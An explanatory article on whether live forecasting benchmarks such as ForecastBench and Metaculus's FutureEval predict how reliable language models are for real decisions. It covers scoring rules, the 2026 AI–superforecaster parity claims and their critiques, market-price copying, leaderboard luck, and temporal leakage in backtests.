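# Do forecasting benchmarks predict how reliable a language model will be in use?

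## What forecasting benchmarks measure and what deployed reliability requires

In a forecasting benchmark, researchers ask a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) how likely some future event is, wait for the outcome, and score the probability the model gave. The questions range from elections and wars to petrol prices and company filings. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, customers of the forecasting start-up Mantic already use its AI when they make trading decisions, and the firm has worked for the British government. A customer can look up how well AI systems score on public tests, but it is harder to find out how well they will do on the customer's own questions.

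### One question, from writing to score

Early in 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked a field of AI systems whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Metaculus's staff write such questions, along with some background and the criteria for settling the answer. According to Metaculus's account of that season, each question was open for an hour and a half, during which the competing programs, or bots, submitted their forecasts. Metaculus's own bots searched the internet for news and then ran a prompt of about 30 lines five times. Following the prompt, the model noted the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer before giving a percentage. Metaculus entered an aggregate of the five forecasts. The question's resolution, the official determination of how it turned out, was Yes.

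Suppose one bot gave an event an 80% chance, another gave it 30%, and the event happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the Brier score of a forecast as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The first bot scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, here −0.22 and −1.20, and higher is better. Metaculus compares two forecasters by multiplying the difference in their logarithmic scores by 100, so the first bot would beat the second by 98 points on this question.

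The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is only slightly worse because the worst possible score is 1. The logarithmic score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 for the same two forecasts and has no lower limit.

Statisticians call both rules proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is p but states f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which doesn't depend on f.

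To judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are trustworthy, we need many forecasts and two separate concepts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. As an example, two imaginary forecasters answer the same ten questions, three of which turn out Yes.

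| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all ten | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| B | 60% on the three that happened, 40% on the seven that did not | 0.16 | −0.51 |

A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. B separates the two groups without error, but its probabilities are miscalibrated, because the 40% events never happened and the 60% events always did. B wins on both scores. Yet a manager who takes precautions against any risk above 35% would, using B's forecasts, take them ten times for three events. With a long enough record, the manager could learn to read B's 40% as "no", but A's record would not allow a similar correction. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that proper scores reward calibration and sharpness (how close the forecasts are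 to 0% or 100%) together. A leaderboard that reports only the average score therefore doesn't show the two separately.

### The main live tests

In a backtest, testers ask the model about events that have already happened and try to withhold everything published since. In a live evaluation, which is the method the best-known benchmarks use, they collect the forecast before the outcome exists.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, takes about half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, and half from public data series. In the original design by Karger and colleagues, an automated system draws 1,000 questions every two weeks from a bank that it refreshes each night. The system creates the dataset questions by filling in templates from the data series. An example is whether the number of protests in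 Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Each dataset question requires eight forecasts, at horizons from seven days to ten years. Half of the 1,000 are pairs of questions, for which the model must also estimate the probability of each combination of outcomes, such as both events happening or neither. Teams receive the set 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time to fill it in by hand. People answer a subset of 200 single questions, including members of the public and superforecasters, whom the organisers define by consistently high accuracy in past tournaments.

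The long-horizon forecasts don't contribute to the score yet, because the earliest ten-year forecasts fall due in 2034. While a market question remained open, Karger and colleagues scored the model by the squared difference between its forecast and the crowd's latest forecast. A model could therefore earn a good provisional score on an open question by agreeing with the crowd, whether or not the crowd was right.

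ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so that higher is better. A perfect score is 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50. Forecaster A above would get 54 and B 60. The leaderboard also adjusts for question difficulty, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

FutureEval is Metaculus's own benchmark, a series that began in 2024 under another name. It has three parts: a leaderboard on which the company runs major models with one fixed prompt, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and human baselines from the platform's users and from hand-picked professionals called Pro Forecasters (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). The main tournament repeats every four months. It includes multiple-choice questions and numerical ones, such as what petrol will cost in April, while ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. According to Metaculus's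 synthesis of its research (2026), its baseline bots also read current news and combine five forecasts, while the baseline models on ForecastBench get no news and answer once. ForecastBench has also accepted outside entries since its October 2025 update, which *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) announced. A model's rank on the two leaderboards can therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the model.

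Some developers test their systems by having them trade on prediction markets instead of applying a scoring rule. The price of a contract implies a probability, and a trader gains, on average, only by correctly identifying prices that are wrong. That is a harder standard than beating a coin toss, but profit also depends on how much the trader stakes. Stair AI (2026) ran 56 AI agents on Polymarket during the 39 days of the football World Cup. It reports that 68% of the agents would have ended with more money had they sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities, and that in 24% of bets the agents went against the outcome that their own reasoning most supported. These figures come from a press release, and the company has a commercial interest in them because it sells tools for auditing AI agents. If the figures are right, the agents made poor decisions from decent forecasts, even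 with no human between the forecast and the bet.

Individual trading records are weaker evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that the start-up FutureSearch gained 6% from June to September 2026 on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer behind another firm, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Results like that attract notice because they are extreme, while people who tried something similar and lost money have no reason to publicize it.

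### Where the results stand

To compare bots with people, Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that its Pro Forecasters do not answer and combines the forecasts of the top ten. It then scores the combined forecasts against those of a team of Pros on a separate set of questions. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
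|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no significant difference (p = 0.935) |

If all the questions were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bot team typically gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 would mean about 1% less. The Pros beat the bot team in every season, clearly in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025. The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which also ranked every participant individually. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

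These last two results do not establish a tie. The spring interval, based on only 99 questions, is consistent with a Pro lead of almost five points. Metaculus also reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, and that the bots made up most of the difference by winning some of the others by a wide margin. That pattern might matter to a user, but the average does not show it. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other two types, though there were too few questions of each type to rely on this result.

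The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AIs. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. The Hindustan Times credits the winning bot to Jeffrey Liang, who says he spent less than 150 hours on it and who beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. The newspaper also notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that the cup, with its four-month horizon, cannot test forecasts over years. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had gone slightly further in July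 with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The cup winner was a bot, which includes a language model, a prompt, a way of searching for news and usually a method of combining several forecasts. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot finished 18th of 173 in the spring tournament. Settings also affect scores. With the same prompt and news source, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points a question at a high reasoning setting and 4.6 at the standard one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. An organisation that types its question into an ordinary chatbot is therefore using a different system from any entered in the cup.

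### What decision support adds

In decision support, a person or organisation uses a model's output when choosing what to do. A benchmark's operators choose hundreds of questions and average the model's scores over them. The decision-maker may have only a dozen questions, all on one subject, and needs several things that the average does not provide.

One requirement for reliability in use is that a model is calibrated on the questions it is used for, and stays calibrated. A model may be well calibrated across politics, sport and finance taken together and still overstate every risk in shipping, because errors elsewhere cancel this one out. Its calibration on shipping may also worsen from one year to the next, because the trade has changed or the supplier has replaced the model. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changing conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

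The forecasts should also be robust, so that a harmless change of wording, a second run or one bad source does not move the probability far. Metaculus's synthesis describes failures from its own tournaments. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Other bots treated open questions as already settled and submitted near-certain answers. Over 300 questions, an 80-point loss lowers the average score by about a quarter of a point, which would hardly show on a leaderboard, but for a firm that had asked only that question, the loss would be the whole result.

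Reliability in use also depends on the kind of error, which the Brier score does not distinguish. A forecast of 20% for an event that happens scores 0.64, and so does a forecast of 80% for an event that does not. A hospital preparing for an outbreak would not treat these errors as equal, because it can tolerate some false alarms but not many misses. Errors are tolerable when they are of the kind that does the user little harm and the user knows in advance which kind to expect. Xu and colleagues make a similar point across fields, arguing that the size of the error alone is not enough to compare a badly calibrated probability, a late warning and a losing trade.

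Finally, reliability in use depends on how people act on a forecast. Reliance is how far a user's final judgement follows the model's advice, and it is appropriate when the user follows good advice and rejects bad advice. The benchmark scores above do not depend on whether a reader believed the forecast. Language models also give reasons for their forecasts, which the Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers, but persuasion helps only if the reasons reflect the quality of the forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can write coherent steps and then reach a conclusion those steps do not support. They add that this is especially hard to catch in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome when the decision must be made.

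### The inference, step by step

Anyone who trusts a deployed system because of its leaderboard score is assuming that a high score shows forecasting skill, that this skill carries over to the user's questions, and that skill on those questions leads to better decisions. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

Psychologists met the same difficulty with exams and personality tests, and their vocabulary is useful here. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim, in this case forecasting skill as opposed to, say, skill at copying the market price. External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test: other questions, other years, other users. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts the outcome that people use the test to predict, as when a university checks entrance marks against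 later grades. For a forecasting benchmark in decision support, the grades would be results in use. (Terms vary. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reserve "criterion validity" for agreement with tests of similar abilities and put the forecast of later performance under "predictive validity".)

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

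Live forecasting tests look good by that standard, for three reasons. First, they score models against real outcomes, such as the price of petrol in April, while most benchmarks use an answer key that somebody wrote, which can be wrong or irrelevant. Second, a model cannot have memorised the answers, because the outcomes don't exist yet when it makes its forecast. With almost every other test of language models, there is a worry that the questions and answers were in the training data. Third, the scoring rules are proper, so a model gains nothing in expectation by sounding surer or vaguer than its evidence allows. An exam that only marks answers right or wrong cannot separate a lucky guess from a well-founded 90%, and decision-makers need that distinction when they weigh consequences against probabilities.

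There is also some evidence that the scores track a stable ability. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ran eight models twice, once with more reasoning and once with less, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. If the scores were mostly noise, that would happen about once in 256 tries, although the pairs shared the same questions and so were not fully independent. Rank on one set of questions also predicted accuracy on another. Metaculus picks its bot team using one group of questions and tests it on another, and in the spring, teams of up to ten high-ranked bots did clearly better on the new questions than a team made of the whole field. Wilson found the same pattern in the summer, when the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

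Both sets, though, came from the same question writers in the same season. A buyer's questions may differ in type as well as subject. Many are conditional, such as "If we enter this market, what happens to our margins?" AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten described the test.

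## Checking what a benchmark score shows

A buyer should check that a model's score reflects skill before asking whether that skill carries over to new questions. ForecastBench is a good benchmark to practise on because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the forecasts and scoring code as well as the rankings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores.

### From a forecast to a leaderboard score

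The institute runs two main leaderboards. Models on the baseline board answer without tools or news, while teams on the tournament board may use any method, such as searching the web or combining several models. Bastani and colleagues explain that a model has to forecast for 50 days before it appears on either board, because earlier scores are unreliable. A model's overall score is the simple average of its scores on market questions and on dataset questions. Newer entries go on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions.

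Raw Brier scores can't fairly rank forecasters who answered different questions, because those with easier questions would look more skilled. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score and subtracts that from the forecaster's score, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the market price implied a 90% chance on the day the forecasts were due, a model forecast 80%, and the event did not happen. The market's score is 0.81 and the model's is 0.64, so the model's adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. If the event had happened, the model would have scored 0.04 and the market 0.01, for an adjusted score of +0.03.

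For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model. It treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question, and noise, and estimates all the forecaster and question numbers together. If everyone does badly on a question, most of the error goes into the question's number. The method can also compare forecasters who have no questions in common, provided that others answered some of each one's questions. Comparisons between new language models and the superforecasters rely on these indirect links. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who had answered theirs in July 2024.

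The last step converts the Brier score to the Brier Index by subtracting its square root from 1 and multiplying by 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, gives the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at that time as about 0.039. The square root of 0.039 is 0.1975, so their index is about 80.3. The best AI system had a Brier score of 0.059, which converts to 75.7. The leaderboard showed 75.8, calculated from unrounded figures.

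*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains an index of 80.3 as the score someone would get by forecasting 80.3% for every event that happened and 19.7% for every event that did not. The index is not the share of questions the forecaster got right. Someone who forecasts 51% for every event that happens and 49% for the rest is on the right side of 50% every time but scores 51.

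The choice of scale also affects how large a gap looks. In April the best AI trailed by 4.5 index points, which Good Judgment described, also correctly, as an error about 50% larger. The institute's projection of when AI would catch up moved from March to May 2027 only because the researchers fitted their straight line to the index instead of the Brier score.

Kučinskas and colleagues also had to withdraw a claim that the index is a strictly proper score. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster minimises that distance on average by saying 0% or 100% rather than the probability they believe. The error doesn't affect the rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores first and then converts the average to the index. A firm that uses the formula for its own questions should also average before converting.

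Index scores from different dates are not comparable either. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) used the leaderboard's history to show that the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score stayed at about −0.0173, the difference between their Brier score (0.0830) and the market's (0.1003) on the 57 market questions that had resolved. To get a positive number, the institute adds the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. That average rose by 37% as harder questions resolved, reaching 0.0769 on August 11, which brought the superforecasters' figure to 0.0596 and their index to 75.6.

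### The parity claim of July 2026

In the first human comparison, in 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model on a set of 200 questions (p < 0.001), as Karger and colleagues reported. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster*, a paper by the developers of a system that searches the news, claimed that the system had matched expert human forecasters on the same benchmark. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten published a widely discussed blog post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and the Forecasting Research Institute responded with its own results.

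The top system on the tournament board came from Cassi AI. It generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model examine their reasoning before producing a final forecast. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and this system (one-sided p = 0.41), two systems from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15), or one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

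Cassi's system was the first identified AI entry to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions, though one anonymous entry also ranked above the median. The institute considered this significant because market questions often call for judgment about novel, one-off events, while language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where looking up figures and working out base rates helps a lot. On dataset questions alone, AI had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard by July.

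A p-value of 0.41 does not show that two forecasters are equal, because a real difference can also produce it when the sample is small, as the human sample is here. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, evidently treating each forecast horizon as a separate question. The two types have equal weight, so the 57 market questions account for half of the superforecasters' overall score.

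The institute warns that the extrapolation from superforecasters' predictions, which it last collected in 2024, becomes less reliable with time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap heavily, which it thinks fits parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. A headline saying that the two cannot yet be told apart would have been equally accurate.

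### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and companies, so it has a financial interest in whether AI can replace them. Its reply to the parity claim, *Not So Fast*, appeared about a week later and repeated several points from Good Judgment's April article. Most of these points can be checked against other sources.

Its main complaint is that the institute compares AI systems that improve every few months with human forecasts frozen in July 2024. By Dominus's count, 39 superforecasters took part, and they forecast once. The weak point in the comparison is the statistical link between the questions they answered and the ones AI systems answer now. The age of the human forecasts alone does not make them a bad sample of what the group could do.

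Dominus tested one possible source of bias in the superforecasters' score, the mix of market prices in their questions. Forecasters find it easier to beat the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, so a forecaster who happened to get more questions near 50% would score better than they deserved. Reweighting the superforecasters' market questions to match the full pool changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a slight improvement, so the mix of prices had not inflated their original score.

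That check does not cover dataset questions. The institute has since published the sources and forms of these questions, and Good Judgment also objects that AI developers can now prepare for them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. A team could tune a system to these forms without improving its judgment about anything else. Nobody seems to have measured how much this has raised the scores.

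Good Judgment also objects to how the superforecasters worked. They answered many questions in little time, mostly alone and with little updating of their forecasts, and each question had about eight forecasters. The company says its smallest commissions use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in. If so, the parity claim applies to the median of individuals working quickly, and a client can learn little from it about the service the company sells. Good Judgment adds that language models have not matched its superforecasters in client work, but it concedes that the sample is small, and it gives no figures.

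One part of the company's caution has a clear precedent. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below as more questions resolved.

The institute plans a new superforecaster round and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early October. Good Judgment fears that another round of the same design would only provide a newer comparison that will become outdated again. It would prefer to have people and AI forecast continuously on questions that decision-makers propose.

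### What repeating the market price would score

On the tournament board's market questions, the institute gives language models the market's price, usually from ten days before the forecasts are due. A model can score well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this in 2025. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, 26 of 122 matched them exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point. At the time, it was the best language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Repeating a price would not help a buyer whose question has no market.

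*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when the market price is withheld, a model may have seen human forecasts in its training data or may find them through search. A claim that it matches the human crowd can then be circular. People can also see the crowd's forecast, but contests and markets reward them for improving on it. The paper therefore suggests giving every system the market price and measuring only how much each system improves on it.

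The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, here the market. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives a skill score of 0.17, meaning that the superforecasters' Brier score was 17% lower (better) than the market's. A forecaster who submits the market's price unchanged gets a skill score of zero.

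ForecastBench's published index does not mark this zero point, so Dominus calculated where it would be. A forecaster who repeated the price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompts is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On questions where both prices are known, its Brier score is 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. Repeating the older price would give an index of 70.93.

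| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Repeats the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The figures for the benchmark's own models come from an experiment in which the institute ran its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The price improved the score in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.7 points, but the models would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. Without the price they were barely better than a coin toss, though someone who saw only the 68.1 might conclude that they were most of the way to superforecaster level.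 The models had no access to news, so a system with search should do better than 51.5 on a question without a market, but the buyer would have to find out how much better.

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, redrawing the entry's questions at random 2,000 times (a bootstrap) to see how much its average could vary by chance. In this test, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 (uncorrected p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (uncorrected p = 0.017).

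Dominus's analysis is an unreviewed forum post written under a pseudonym, but other sources support parts of it. Bastani and colleagues independently describe the adjustment by the market's Brier score, the ten-day-old price, and the equal weighting of question types. The index formula comes from the institute, and applying it to Dominus's inputs reproduces the superforecasters' published score of 75.6. The April figure of 80.3 matches Good Judgment's. Dominus cites the lines of ForecastBench's code that select the scoring method and links to the code for the reanalysis. But the counts of 442 and zero, and the results with and without the price, depend on Dominus's processing of the published forecasts, so it would be worth rerunning the reanalysis before relying on them.

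The main finding is also worded too strongly. Dominus says that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the due date, which is ten days more recent and has an adjusted score of zero. A model that copied the price in its prompt would score about 0.0076 below that on average, and with enough questions the test would count it as significantly worse. Measured against the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, still three-quarters of them, score no better than a model that copied that price, though this count involves no significance test. Some entries may also have beaten the price they saw without beating the later one.

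A smaller oddity is that Dominus reports more entries significantly worse than the market after the correction (442) than before it (437), when a correction normally reduces the number. The increase is possible if the two counts use different thresholds, but the post does not explain it.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It estimates that leading models add almost no information to a market price, and that this has not improved with newer models. It also estimates that superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one human round available. This preprint is also unreviewed, and it does not independently confirm the earlier finding because it uses the same benchmark.

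Up to 67% of the forecasts in some anonymous entries are within half a percentage point of a market price, but this doesn't prove that those systems copy the market. Half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where good forecasters will often agree with the market anyway. The superforecasters also used the market price.

A system's written reasons sometimes show where its forecast came from. The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US Federal Reserve rate decisions, using a backtest that started in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and it wrote in its rationale for one meeting that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Still, a bank that already follows futures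 prices would learn little from a system that relies on them.

### Luck at the top of the table

Questions from the same period often depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics for 2025. A careful forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible election winners and average the two, but a system that recklessly treated one winner as certain would do very well or very badly on many questions at once.

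The paper makes this point precise with a coin example. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether a long series of later tosses will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Three forecasters each assign a fixed probability of heads to every toss in the series and receive a logarithmic score (higher is better). Their expected scores per toss are as follows.

| Forecast for every toss | If heads are likelier | If tails are likelier | Average of the two |
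|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 heads | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The third forecaster, who is honest about the hidden coin, has the best average score but almost never wins a long series, because one of the other two will have guessed right. Under a proper score, honesty gives the best expected result but not the best chance of coming first. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same conflict on Metaculus, where prizes for the top few places gave people a reason to distort their probabilities. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to aiming for the best chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

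It is unclear whether language models gamble in this way, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current ones are consistent enough to do it well. But a leaderboard can produce the same result even if no model gambles. If many systems with different biases enter, those whose biases happen to suit the year's events will rank highest. The leader's score is therefore likely to overstate its skill, which is called the winner's curse. With 500 equally skilled entries and independent errors, the best would appear about three standard errors better than it really was. ForecastBench entries share many questions, so their errors are correlated and the effect should be smaller, but a buyer who chooses the top entry is still selecting partly for luck.

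Dominus makes a related calculation for the roughly 90 of 527 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. If none of the 90 had any real advantage, chance would still make about two look significantly better than the market, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that their uncorrected p-values still deserve attention because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This argument works well for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark's design from the start, but less well for Cassi's system. The institute singled out that system because it ranked so high on largely the same resolved questions that Dominus tested a few weeks later.

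The margin of error on a difference in scores shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on about 1,900 questions and found a difference in score of 0.0005 (p = 0.85), too small to tell them apart. Its own system's clearest lead was 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003 either way on 1,810 questions. By the same rule, 57 questions would give a margin of about 0.017, which is roughly the uncertainty Dominus found around the superforecasters' lead over the market and about as large as that lead.

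Adding questions about the same few months does not remove the problem of shared causes, since one election or epidemic can affect them all. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. The forecasts must start from different dates, because otherwise the same unknown event can lie ahead of them all. A leaderboard user can do a simple version of this by noting the top entries now and checking how the same systems do in later rounds. The institute's own stability analysis, as Dominus summarises it, suggests that about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there once they have 50 days of results. That is enough to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between first and third place.

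### Why backtests deserve less weight

A live test takes months to produce results, so many developers use backtests, which can score a model on thousands of questions the same day. Backtests are vulnerable to temporal leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model and raises its score.

A model can sometimes infer the answers from how the questions were selected. Paleka and colleagues imagine a backtest run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this kind of reason. A third dataset consisted of questions that a language model had written from news articles, which mostly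 report things that happened. A small, old model with no access to news learned to answer the yes-or-no questions in this dataset with over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same approach reached 55% on ordinary Metaculus questions.

Search engines also leak information about later events, even when the tester restricts results by date. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page, apparently from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Those pages may well predate the cutoff, but today's ranking algorithm seems to have favored them because of what happened later.

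A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They note that this might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

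Paleka and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, don't claim to have proved that leakage inflated any particular result. But some impressive results have looked fragile. Metaculus's synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026*, describes a backtest on 177 questions where a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The model won only after its probabilities received a statistical correction that the crowd's did not, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. The same synthesis lists a score of 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111, from two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. Metaculus does not accept such results as conclusive and wants to see the systems in live tournaments.

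A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. For each of five leading models, they compared scores on the earlier and later halves of a set of ForecastBench questions. All the questions resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so none of the answers could be in its training data. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, which is the pattern auditors take for leakage. The likely reason is that a model knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones.

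Even partial leakage can improve a score substantially. If a model would have forecast 40% without leakage and the event happened, its Brier score would have been 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. That is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome with certainty.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate the inflation and correct the score for it. The first compares a model's errors on questions that resolved just before and just after a known cutoff. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff indicates leakage, because memorised answers stop there, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The second measures how accuracy changes over the same period in another model that cannot have seen any of the answers, and attributes any extra change in the model being tested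 to leakage. Both methods detected the leaked answers that Zhang and Stadie had planted in models.

Among leading models, the researchers found a clear sign of leakage at the cutoff in one case. The common check would have made five other cases look suspicious, but the researchers found no significant leakage in them at the dates they tested. They warn that their methods could miss small effects. A buyer offered a backtested score can ask the developer for one of these corrections or for live results from the same system.

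## Comparing the benchmark's questions with the ones a decision-maker asks

A model can do well in a live test, with no leakage, on questions a buyer would never ask. To check for this, the buyer has to compare the test's questions with their own.

### Listing the questions

The best starting point is a list of questions the organisation has asked over the past year or two, taken from meeting minutes, risk registers and emails. People who compile the list from memory may write down neat yes-or-no questions and forget the awkward ones. For each question, the buyer notes the subject, the time until the outcome, the form of the answer, the data a forecaster would have, and what would settle it. The buyer then counts the benchmark questions that have the same features.

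A hypothetical food packaging company that wants to track regulation until the autumn of 2028 might include these five questions in its list.

| Question | Horizon and format | Data available | What would settle it | Nearest benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator publish its draft rule by March? | 5 months, yes or no | Official timetable, past delays | Publication | Political questions from prediction markets |
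| What fee per tonne will the final rule set? | 18 months, a number | The draft, fees in other countries | The final rule | FutureEval's numerical questions, at shorter horizons |
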